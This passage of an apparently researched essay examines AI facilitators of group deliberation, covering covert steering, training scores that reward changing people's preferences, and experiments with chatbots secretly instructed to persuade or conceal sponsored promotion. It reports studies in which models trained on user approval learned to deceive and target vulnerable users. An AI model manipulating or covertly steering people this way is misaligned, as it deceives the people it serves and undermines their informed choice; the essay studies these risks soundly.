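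The researchers suggest that people may have weighed the arguments and refined their views, which is the purpose of reflection, or that the AI may have steered them. They lean towards the first explanation because the differences between conditions had disappeared by the end. From the first survey to the last, opinions moved by 0.73 points in the AI condition, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after the video. Those who had watched the video changed their minds more during the discussion. On this reading, the AI gave people some of the benefit of a discussion before it began.

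Equal average distances do not rule out steering, because they do not measure direction. If everyone in one group moves a point towards a policy and everyone in another moves a point away from it, the average distance is the same. The researchers also report that the direction of change did not differ between the conditions, which is better evidence. But that result covers the whole experiment, including a ten-minute conversation with other people that could have corrected any effect the AI had. If a council used the same AI to prepare residents for an online vote, with no discussion afterwards, the relevant result would be the shift of 0.42.

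The instructions could also steer opinion even if the AI favours no side, because they let it introduce one argument that competes with the user's view. Suppose eight of the twelve residents support the tax cut and four oppose it. If the AI gives each of them a competing argument, it will argue against the tax cut eight times and for it four times. If each argument had the same small effect, support for the tax cut would fall, even though the AI treated all the residents alike. In a town where most people opposed the tax cut, the same AI would increase support for it. The researchers saw no sign of bias on their three policies, but they warn that a carefully designed neutral AI could still steer opinion unintentionally.

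### Speaking for the junior member

Everybody in these experiments had equal standing. On a real panel, a junior employee may sit beside her managers, or a tenant beside his landlord, and an AI might help the less powerful person by saying what they don't dare to say. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 groups. In each group, three people played seniors and one played a junior who disagreed with them. The groups made workplace decisions, such as whom to promote to team leader.

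In some discussions, an AI posted a challenge to the majority's view after every eight messages. In others, it also rephrased any private messages the junior sent it and posted them as its own opinion. Because the AI posted challenges regularly, the seniors could not tell which of its messages came from the junior. A lone objection would have shown that somebody in the group disagreed.

Juniors who had the private channel took part more, but they were less satisfied and felt less psychological safety, which is the belief that one can speak up without suffering for it. Lee and colleagues had expected the channel's anonymity to make them feel safer. The AI that only made its own challenges improved both the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. According to Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, the seniors dismissed the AI's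 messages because they didn't come from a person. A junior who had used the channel then watched her colleagues dismiss her opinion and could not say that it was hers.

Neither version changed the decisions much. Lee and Lee report that 80% of decisions followed the seniors' preference across all conditions. With three seniors against one junior, the majority would usually win anyway, and 24 groups are too few to reveal a modest effect.

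These groups ignored an opinion that the AI had restated, whereas Parisi and colleagues think that restating a proposal made it more powerful. The results may differ because of whom the AI credited. In the charity discussions, it repeated splits under the names of the people who had suggested them and asked the others to respond, but in the workplace discussions it presented a person's view as its own. A group that pays little attention to an AI's opinions may still trust its account of what the group has said. If so, a facilitator that never gives an opinion can still use its most effective means of influence, which is restating what members have said.

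The private channel also differs from ordinary facilitation because its designers meant it to help one side. They told the AI to hide which objections came from the junior member, so the senior members could not know when they were answering a colleague. This secrecy may be justified where dissenters risk punishment. But a facilitator that secretly carries messages for one member is no longer managing the discussion for the whole group, and a manager could use the same channel just as easily.

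## Whether a facilitator can be without a goal

The designers of that workplace channel set up their AI to help one side. A company selling facilitation software to councils would instead promise a goal-free facilitator, one with no preference among the library, the shelter and the tax cut. In a stricter sense, a goal-free facilitator would not pursue agreement or equal speaking time either. Whether either kind can exist depends on what "goal" means, and people use the word for at least four things.

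### Instructions, scores, tendencies and purposes

An instruction is what somebody tells the facilitator to do, such as "help the group agree". A score is the quantity that training or selection raises, such as the proportion of panels that reach agreement. A tendency is a regular pattern in the facilitator's behaviour, such as always taking up the library first. A purpose is what the people who deploy the facilitator want to achieve with it. The council may want a decision it can defend, and the supplier may want the council to renew its contract.

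A facilitator can have a tendency, an instruction, a score or a purpose without having the other three. The clerk whose list always helped the same proposal had only a tendency. A council leader might install software to help the tax cut and find that it makes no difference, in which case the software has a purpose but no tendency. If Gemini caused the women's fund's losses in Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment, it had a tendency without an instruction.

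Training a system to maximize a score can give it tendencies that nobody intended. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A council that tested a facilitator trained this way on a few ordinary panels would probably see nothing wrong.

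A score can also shape a facilitator's instructions. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used software to write a language model's rulebook for running discussions, without changing the model itself. The software proposed new rules based on transcripts of three-person discussions, the participants' feedback and the results. A second language model then compared unlabelled messages written under the old and new rulebooks, and its verdicts helped decide which rules were kept. The researchers had first adjusted this judge until it agreed fairly well with human raters. The final rulebook has 53 rules in plain English, on matters such as when to stay silent and whom to ask. A reader of the rulebook would see the facilitator's instructions but not the judge's preferences that helped shape them.

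Liu and colleagues also told the facilitator to stay neutral when groups discussed contested policies. Participants still moved towards the policies by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and the shift was the same under the new rulebook as under the hand-written prompts it replaced. Every group had a facilitator, so the discussion alone may have caused the shift. Only a comparison with unfacilitated groups could show whether the facilitator tended to steer participants despite being told to stay neutral.

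### When changing people pays

Recommender systems show that a score can reward a system for influencing people even if no one instructs it to. Suppose a recommender earns points when a user likes what it shows her. Showing her item A earns 0.6 today and doesn't change her tastes, so the recommender will earn 0.6 again tomorrow. Showing her item B earns only 0.5 today, but it changes her tastes so that the recommender will earn 0.8 tomorrow. Over the two days, B earns 1.3 points and A earns 1.2.

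*A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2*

*B: 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3*

A system that maximises today's points picks A, and one that maximises the two-day total picks B. The second system changes the user because doing so raises the total, although nobody told it to change her.

Even a tiny change raises the total reward if the system counts enough days. If B raised the later reward only to 0.61 a day, it would fall 0.1 behind A on the first day and catch up by 0.01 on each day after that, drawing level on day 11 and leading from day 12. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this for a simple model in which a person can switch once from one set of preferences to another. If the switch raises the average reward in the long run, a system that maximises the person's satisfaction at each moment has an incentive to cause it, provided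 the system looks far enough ahead.

A facilitator rewarded for agreement can also raise its score in two ways. It can look for a division of the money that all twelve residents would accept with their current views, or it can change the residents' minds until they accept one. Deliberation is meant to produce some changes of mind, such as those that follow when a resident reports that the shelter's building has failed its fire inspection. Others come from tiredness or embarrassment, but they raise the score just as much.

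Such a score also treats the proposals unequally. If nine residents arrive favouring the tax cut and three favouring the shelter, agreement on the tax cut requires three people to change their minds, while agreement on the shelter requires nine. A facilitator that has learned to get agreement as easily as possible will probably push towards whatever most people already wanted, whether that is the tax cut or the shelter. The Habermas Machine's participants also tended to move towards the initial majority view.

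Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes could change. A short-sighted recommender maximised engagement at each step, and a far-sighted one maximised total engagement over all steps. The researchers then valued the items users chose using three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

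| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with the other two measures added to its score | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create and worst on the other two measures. The short-sighted one also shifted tastes, but less. Changing how the far-sighted recommender was scored reduced its engagement by 30% but greatly improved its results on the other two measures. The simulation shows how the incentive works but not how common it is, because the researchers deliberately made users with certain tastes more predictable and therefore more profitable.

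An incentive can also have no effect on a system's behavior until the training method changes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which a selfish move gains half a point at once but loses a whole point in the next round. A learner that ignores the future should always make the selfish move, and under ordinary training almost all learners did. They then trained many learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The points for each move stayed the same, but learners now often gave up points in one round to gain more in the next.

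A supplier could unknowingly repeat this experiment by training a facilitator only on how helpful each message is, trying out twenty versions, and keeping the ones whose towns report the most agreement after six months. A council that tries five products and keeps the one whose panels cause the least trouble is also selecting for results, even if every product was instructed to be neutral.

### What real feeds do

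Evidence from real platforms matters more than evidence from simulated users, who change in whatever way their designers choose. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased support for Republican policy priorities by 4.7 percentage points. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching had no significant effect on party identification or on affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

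Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was switched off. This may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. Similarly, a council that removes its facilitator for one meeting and sees no change could wrongly conclude that the facilitator had no influence, if the panel has already picked up the facilitator's habits.

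The result does not show that anyone at X wanted to make users more conservative. According to Gauthier and colleagues, an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a ranking system polarised its audience when it rewarded engagement and personalised the results, though neither feature is an instruction to polarise anyone.

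A system with a declared purpose, however, may do little to achieve it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They tested five ranking algorithms, four of which they had chosen to reduce polarisation. On average, the five reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Piccardi and colleagues had earlier achieved a 2.1-point change on X in ten days. Seven of the ten main outcomes showed no significant change, including empathy for the other side, news knowledge and support for partisan violence. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a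 platform that made the same changes for everyone might have a larger effect.

### Designing the goal out

A fixed script does not learn from results, so it has no score. It may still serve its writer's purpose, as the partisan scripts at Yale did, and it repeats any tendency it has every time it is used. A script that presses for a decision at a fixed time, for example, helps whichever proposal is ahead then. Scripts also work poorly in live conversation. Participants in Liu and colleagues' first study often found the AI's fixed procedures rushed and pushy. Reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale with the learned rulebook, but the two studies used different people, so the rulebook may not be the cause.

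Drawing lots removes the bias of a fixed order, but only among the items in the draw. If an online consultation shows residents a random selection of comments, and 80% of the comments favour a tax cut, then about 80% of what residents read will favour it. Random exposure can also change people's tastes. In a simulation from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), users became more interested in whatever they saw, and their tastes drifted even when the recommendations were completely random.

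Another approach is to withhold information about the options' merits from the facilitator, which removes one reason for it to favour any of them. The AI in Córdova and colleagues' hiring task was not given the candidates' ratings, but it still changed both the discussion and the results. After adjusting for how much the groups talked, those with a facilitator sent almost 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate. Groups with a shared facilitator also revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one.

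This kind of ignorance ends when people start talking, because the facilitator reads what they say. It was also easier to arrange in the experiment than it would be on a council panel, because a language model has no associations with candidates called A, B and C. It does have associations from its training with terms like "homeless shelter" and "tax cut", and it has to read such terms to summarise a discussion about homelessness.

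A facilitator that may only ask questions cannot describe the proposals or suggest a split. Liu and colleagues' rulebook went partway towards this by preferring one focused question to a set of figures that might anchor the group. When the facilitator relied on this kind of rule, the judge preferred its messages to those from the hand-written prompts 61% to 65% of the time. But questions can also steer a group. Asking "What will it cost to run?" only about the shelter will put it at a disadvantage. The choice of whom to ask matters too, and some participants in the first study complained that the AI followed up with only one or two of them. A questions-only rule limits the instruction but doesn't change the score or most of the tendencies.

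### Changing the score

Rewarding each message separately removes the incentive to make changes that help only later, such as wearing down a stubborn resident over several meetings. It leaves an incentive to do anything that works immediately. The example in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper is clickbait, which gets a click but later loses the user's trust. A system that optimizes one step at a time will show clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer period may not, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

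It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues ran a standard learning method on their game and set it to give future points no weight. In three of five runs, it still made the far-sighted move 80% to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last move, so its estimates credited each move with points that the previous one had earned. Liu and colleagues' judge looks short-sighted because it compared single messages, but the software that proposed the rules had read how whole conversations ended.

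As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues kept moving learners between copies of the game so that none could benefit from its own earlier moves. A supplier could similarly train each version of its facilitator on a different panel every evening. Their method worked well in simple tests but failed in their simulation of a news recommender.

Farquhar and colleagues propose a more selective change that removes only the points a system earns by changing people. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and its proper state is hard to specify, and they suggest political beliefs as an example. Their path-specific objective scores an action as if it had not affected the delicate part. In their illustration, an agent could reach an ice cream faster by pushing a person off the path into a river. The push earns no points under this objective, so the agent goes the long way round.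 But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short cut.

For a council, the score might be how acceptable the final division would be to residents if they held the opinions they would have reached without a facilitator. Changing their minds would then not raise the score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) holds that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it to achieve its objective. By that definition, a facilitator whose objective is this score would not intend to change anyone's opinion.

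It could still change opinions as a side effect. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, the new objective slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it. They conclude that the method is safe only where the delicate part can withstand unintended pushes, which they say is hard to prove. Somebody must also estimate what residents would otherwise have thought, which generally requires assumptions as well as experiments. The method has another drawback for deliberation, because if the woman who knows about the fire inspection would have stayed silent without a facilitator, getting her to speak does not improve the facilitator's score.

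A system that only predicts which proposal is likely to win can still steer the panel, even with no instruction to bring anything about, because people may act on a prediction they hear. Suppose the panel is torn between the library and the shelter. When the software predicts the library, the library wins 70% of the time, and when it predicts the shelter, the shelter wins 60% of the time. Software trained on these results to be accurate will predict the library, because the panel is more likely to follow that prediction.

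Krueger and colleagues built a simple version of this problem, in which a program had to predict two random numbers and could make one easier to predict later by guessing the other badly. Ordinary training did not produce this strategy, but training that copied the most successful programs often did. The supplier can remove the incentive to influence panels by training its software only on panels that never saw a forecast, but the forecast may still sway any panel that sees it.

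Residents could also choose the facilitator's goal themselves. They might ask it to get a unanimous decision by nine o'clock, or to make sure everyone speaks, whether or not they agree. The facilitator would then serve the group's purpose instead of the supplier's or the council's, which is more legitimate, but it would still have a goal. It would also need a way to respond when the group changes its mind. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and help her order some. Similarly, a panel might ask for a decision by nine, learn about the fire inspection at half past eight, and want to adjourn.

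If a panel's goal changes during deliberation, a facilitator that keeps to the first request holds the panel to a goal it no longer has. A facilitator scored on satisfying the latest request has an incentive to influence that request. The 2024 paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each one either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often allows the system only to do nothing.

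### Is it enough to have no favourite?

Supporters of the tax cut and supporters of the library may never agree on the right result, but both can accept a chair who isn't working against them. That is the best reason for asking only that a facilitator have no preferred outcome. Such a facilitator may have accidental tendencies, but it will not try to evade correction, so the council can deal with them one at a time. A ban on all influence would be worse because it would rule out inviting the silent resident to speak. Krueger and colleagues similarly argue that software with no incentive to change people's preferences is different from software with an incentive to preserve them, and is often better, because good arguments and evidence ought to change people's minds.

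The argument works well against deliberate steering but is weaker against a large accidental tendency that nobody has found yet. It also depends on everyone being able to agree on what good facilitation is, and mediators disagree about that. Liu and colleagues note that mediators in some traditions aim to empower people and help them recognise one another, while those in others try to reframe the story of the conflict or manage a negotiation between interests.

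In the study, participants with the learned rulebook felt slightly more comfortable speaking and reported less friction. But the share of groups that agreed unanimously on a charity fell from 88.2% to 83.8%, and the share that agreed on a valid division of money in a negotiation fell from 84.6% to 76.8%. Both declines could be due to chance. If they were real, someone would have to decide how many agreements to give up for a calmer discussion, and more data could not settle that.

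Keeping a discussion calm may also favour one proposal over another. A resident who has been sleeping in her car has good reason to be angry, and a facilitator that keeps anger down will probably weaken the case for the shelter more than the case for the library. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, one of the two algorithms that clearly reduced polarisation did so partly by moving insults and moral outrage down the feed. Across all five algorithms, participants felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own, and a party organiser could reasonably object to that. Stray and colleagues accept that designing algorithms to shift such attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. Their stated aim of making conflict constructive, rather than eliminating it, is still a goal.

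A facilitator can therefore have no preference among the three proposals, but it must have some preferences about the process, because otherwise it would have no reason to call on one resident before another, or to speak at all. A preference about the process can also favour a proposal. For example, rewarding a facilitator for agreement favours whatever most residents wanted when they arrived. A supplier could honestly say that its facilitator has no preferred outcome, meaning that nobody wanted it to favour one or instructed it to. The score it learned from could still have helped the tax cut in every town where most people already supported it, and residents would need to know what that score was before they could object to it.

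## Whether people notice that they are being steered

Publishing the score used to train a facilitator would let residents object to it before a meeting, but would not help them see its effects during one. Steering is undisclosed if nobody has told the participants about it, and unnoticed if they don't see it happening. A council could state on page nine of its terms that the software's summaries lean towards the majority, and every resident could have forgotten this by the time a summary appeared. A resident could also notice, without being told, that every summary ended with the library.

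People can also notice influence without resisting it. The resident who notices the pattern may still vote for the library, either because the summaries gave her a good reason or because she cannot tell how much of her enthusiasm came from them. To resist, she would have to notice both that the facilitator's summaries favor the library and that they have influenced her.

### What one participant can see

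Some steering is obvious in a single conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recounts how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The claims stood out because they were unrelated to the subject. A facilitator that steers towards the library doesn't stand out in this way, because the library is one of the things everyone came to discuss.

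Its lean would show up in the results of many panels, but each resident sees only one. Suppose panels choose the library a third of the time with a fair facilitator and half the time with one that steers. A resident starts the evening thinking there is a 10% chance that the facilitator steers, and the library wins. By Bayes' rule, the chance should now be

*(0.1 × 1/2) ÷ (0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.14.*

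Her suspicion has risen only from 10% to 14%, which hardly justifies a complaint. Talking to the other eleven residents won't help much, because they all saw the same discussion and result.

A resident can notice steering more easily if she knows something about the subject. If she has read the library's accounts, she will notice when the summary leaves out its running costs. But she still can't tell whether the software leaves out library running costs in every town or just happened to omit them tonight.

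### Writing with a biased assistant

The experiments that first raised the question of whether people notice being steered by language models were about writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others used an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly set to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

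People with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue its side in any given sentence. Laziness could explain this, since pressing a key to accept each suggested word is easier than thinking of one's own, but their answers to a later survey also shifted. Among unaided writers, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it. The shifts were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

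Few people noticed the steering. Only 10% of writers denied that the assistant's suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" when it agreed with them, compared with 30% when it disagreed. The question was poor, because someone who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible had no good way to answer it. The researchers also worked out who agreed with the assistant by asking people afterwards what they had thought beforehand, and the assistant had already slightly influenced those memories. Still, the gap makes sense, because a bias towards one's own opinion looks like good judgment. On a council panel, opponents of the library would be best placed to notice that a facilitator favours it, but they would also have a motive to complain about a fair facilitator.

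Writers who disagreed with the assistant were the most likely to notice its bias, but only about 20% of them said that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 34% of those who agreed with it.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people, who were shown replays of their writing sessions, and on the logs of 1,291 sessions. The writing assistant's suggestions tended to arrive before writers had worked out what they wanted to say. The writers then spent their effort judging the suggestion and building on it, so it often set the direction of the essay. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the finished text, even after the researchers allowed for copied words. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

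Designers of AI mediators similarly defend them by saying that participants may reject any draft. That right is valuable, but the writers had it too, and the assistant still chose their starting point. The Habermas Machine's users rarely felt unwanted pressure, but this offers little reassurance, since people who feel in control would report the same thing whether or not the machine had influenced them.

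*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later pair of experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues that tested some other explanations. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its view on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The effect was weaker among participants who instead read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, so the information alone doesn't explain the shift. Even the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions moved towards the assistant's view, though people who refuse every suggestion may differ from the rest in other ways.

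The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Most users called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

Writers can also see what an AI has done to their text and keep it anyway. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Readers thought the assisted writers were more opinionated, competent and privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but they preferred the assisted version even after the researchers pointed them out. When the researchers trained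 models to distort less, users accepted the models' text less often, so a supplier that follows its customers' preferences would probably put the distortion back.

### Dividing a budget with a biased adviser

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used a task much closer to the council's. The researchers asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a mayor and divide money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each person proposed a division, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final one. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be liberal, conservative or neutral, without telling the participants.

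Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and raised funding for veterans by 5.5 and public safety by 3.0. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and welfare by 3.4, and cut public safety by 6.6. The biased chatbots used similar rhetorical techniques to the neutral one but differed in emphasis. The conservative chatbot talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness, so a mayor who sees only one conversation may find nothing wrong with a remark about safe streets.

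Afterwards, 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. To judge how good people are at spotting bias, we would also need to know how many said the same of the neutral chatbot, because being asked about bias can make people suspicious. Those who spotted the bias were swayed about as much as those who did not. This looks like influence that people noticed but failed to resist, though the evidence is weak because only about a hundred people spotted the bias, and they were not a random selection. The people the chatbot pushed hardest may have been the most likely to notice, which could hide a real benefit of noticing.

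The neutral chatbot had an effect too. After using it in a separate task to learn about obscure policies that liberals usually support, both Democrats and Republicans viewed those policies more favourably. No comparison group learned about the policies another way, so the facts alone may have persuaded participants. Neither they nor the researchers could tell whether they were learning or being steered.

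The largest covert effect in these studies comes from shopping. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so about 20% of people would have chosen one without any promotion. When the books were promoted through placement in search results, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot promoted them. Most people did not notice the promotion, and fewer than 10% noticed it when the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its purpose.

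People care less about which free book they get than about how their town spends its money, so we shouldn't expect a facilitator to shift a panel by 40 points. But like a panel's members, the bookshop's users had come specifically to make the choice in question, and the chatbot could discuss the options throughout.

### Persuasion in the open

Influence does not require secrecy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people talk with one of 19 language models instructed to change people's minds on one of 707 political issues. Of the strategies they compared, supplying information worked best, and conversations with more checkable claims persuaded more.

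*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The debaters, four of them former world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI also moved opinions by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did, and it increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

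Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Even then it moved opinions by nearly 10 points, so an AI facilitator that writes only brief messages could still persuade people if told to.

Participants in these conversations could tell that their partner was arguing for something, but not whether the partner was human. They were bad at judging the arguments. Whether they felt that the partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

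Knowing that they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to protect people either. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that everyone in two studies of voters knew they were talking to an AI, and it still shifted their views. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* puts the shift in the American trials at nearly four points out of a hundred after about six minutes. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that such models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

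When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these studies had people use a persuasive system and made sure that the subject came up. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when the subject doesn't have to come up. They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks.

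For 1,422 of them, the chatbot now had a secret instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work. It was to do this whenever there was a natural opening, in a sentence or two and at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot. The last 632 also kept it, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

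The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the covert arguments would have changed its support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error on the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true change may be zero.

Part of the problem was that people rarely talk to a chatbot about anything close to basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested questions to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% never encountered it. But low exposure does not explain everything, because the estimated effect on people who did hear an argument was still only 0.068.

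This comparison doesn't show that secrecy weakens persuasion, because the conversations also differed in length and timing. The open conversation contained far more about basic income (a median of 212 words, against 54 in a covert one), and people answered the survey right after it, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old. A smaller experiment during the first four weeks gives a better idea of the effect of secrecy. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to be either positive about it or balanced.

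| What the chatbot did | Did the topic come up? | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks | For 60% of people | 0.034 |
| Was covertly positive about social media in one task | Researchers paid people to discuss it | 0.168 |
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | For everyone | 0.36 |

The middle row is the best guide to a panel, where the topic always comes up. If opinions follow a bell curve and split evenly, a shift of 0.168 standard deviations would raise support from 50% to about 57%. Part of the measured shift remained three weeks later.

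Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more suspicious than users of the ordinary one. They rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher for bias, and they were less willing to recommend it, but they did not trust it less. The open conversation raised the same two ratings by 1.55 and 1.28. It was about ten times as persuasive as the covert chatbot and raised these ratings ten to twelve times as much. The covert estimates are too imprecise for this similarity to mean much, but there is no sign that the covert chatbot persuaded people more for the same amount of suspicion. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more often or more forcefully to have much effect, and would then be easier to catch.

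That reasoning applies better to users of a general chatbot than to members of a panel. A facilitator can steer a panel without bringing up the library where it's irrelevant, and most members will use the facilitator only once, with no sense of how it usually behaves.

### Whether warnings help

Telling people that they are being steered may not reduce the effect. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some writers about the assistant's bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither group's views shifted any less. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

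*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found, by contrast, that a short warning cut the change in people's political opinions by 48%, with a range from 37% to 60%. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with a language model instructed to change their view on a political question. Some first read a few sentences warning that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Also telling people which side the model would take made no significant difference. Trust in AI generally did not fall much, if at all. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which studied a different task, also found that a warning made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias.

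The kind of influence may explain the difference. A person talking to a chatbot can discount what it tells her once she knows that it may favor one side. When she writes with an assistant, she is thinking about her own sentence, and the suggestion has already given her an idea by the time she judges it. This fits what Bhat and colleagues heard in their interviews. But the experiments also differed in their topics, warnings and measures, and nobody has compared the two kinds of influence under the same warning.

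A software facilitator speaks in its own voice, as a debater does, but most of what it says comes from the participants' remarks. A resident who has read that the software may try to persuade her will listen for its arguments, but she will hear a list of points her neighbours made. If the software steers her through its choice of points, the warning has directed her attention to the wrong thing. A warning may also lead residents to discount accurate information, such as a reminder that the shelter's building failed its fire inspection.

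### From one person to a panel

Nearly all the systems in these experiments had instructions to favour a side, so their effects are probably larger than those of a facilitator that steers by accident. They also dealt with one person at a time. In a group, the members can correct the facilitator and one another. Suppose a facilitator leans towards the library, seven of the twelve residents agree with it, and each resident notices the lean at the rates that Jakesch and colleagues found: 10% for those who agree and 30% for those who don't. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

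*1 − 0.9⁷ × 0.7⁵ = 0.92.*

A panel would then be much harder to fool than a lone writer. The figure is optimistic, because people who hear the same smooth summary will tend to miss the same things. Someone who notices also has to speak up and be believed. Most of those who notice will be the library's opponents, and the other seven may dismiss their complaint as resentment at losing.

Members can also pass a shift in opinion on to others. When Röttger and colleagues showed AI-assisted paragraphs to another 8,798 readers, the readers were more persuaded where the AI had distorted the writing more. Bias in rewritten posts could spread through a consultation this way, and something similar could happen in a meeting. If a facilitator's question gives a resident an idea and she argues for it sincerely, her neighbours have no reason to connect it with the software, and a warning about AI wouldn't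 make them doubt her.

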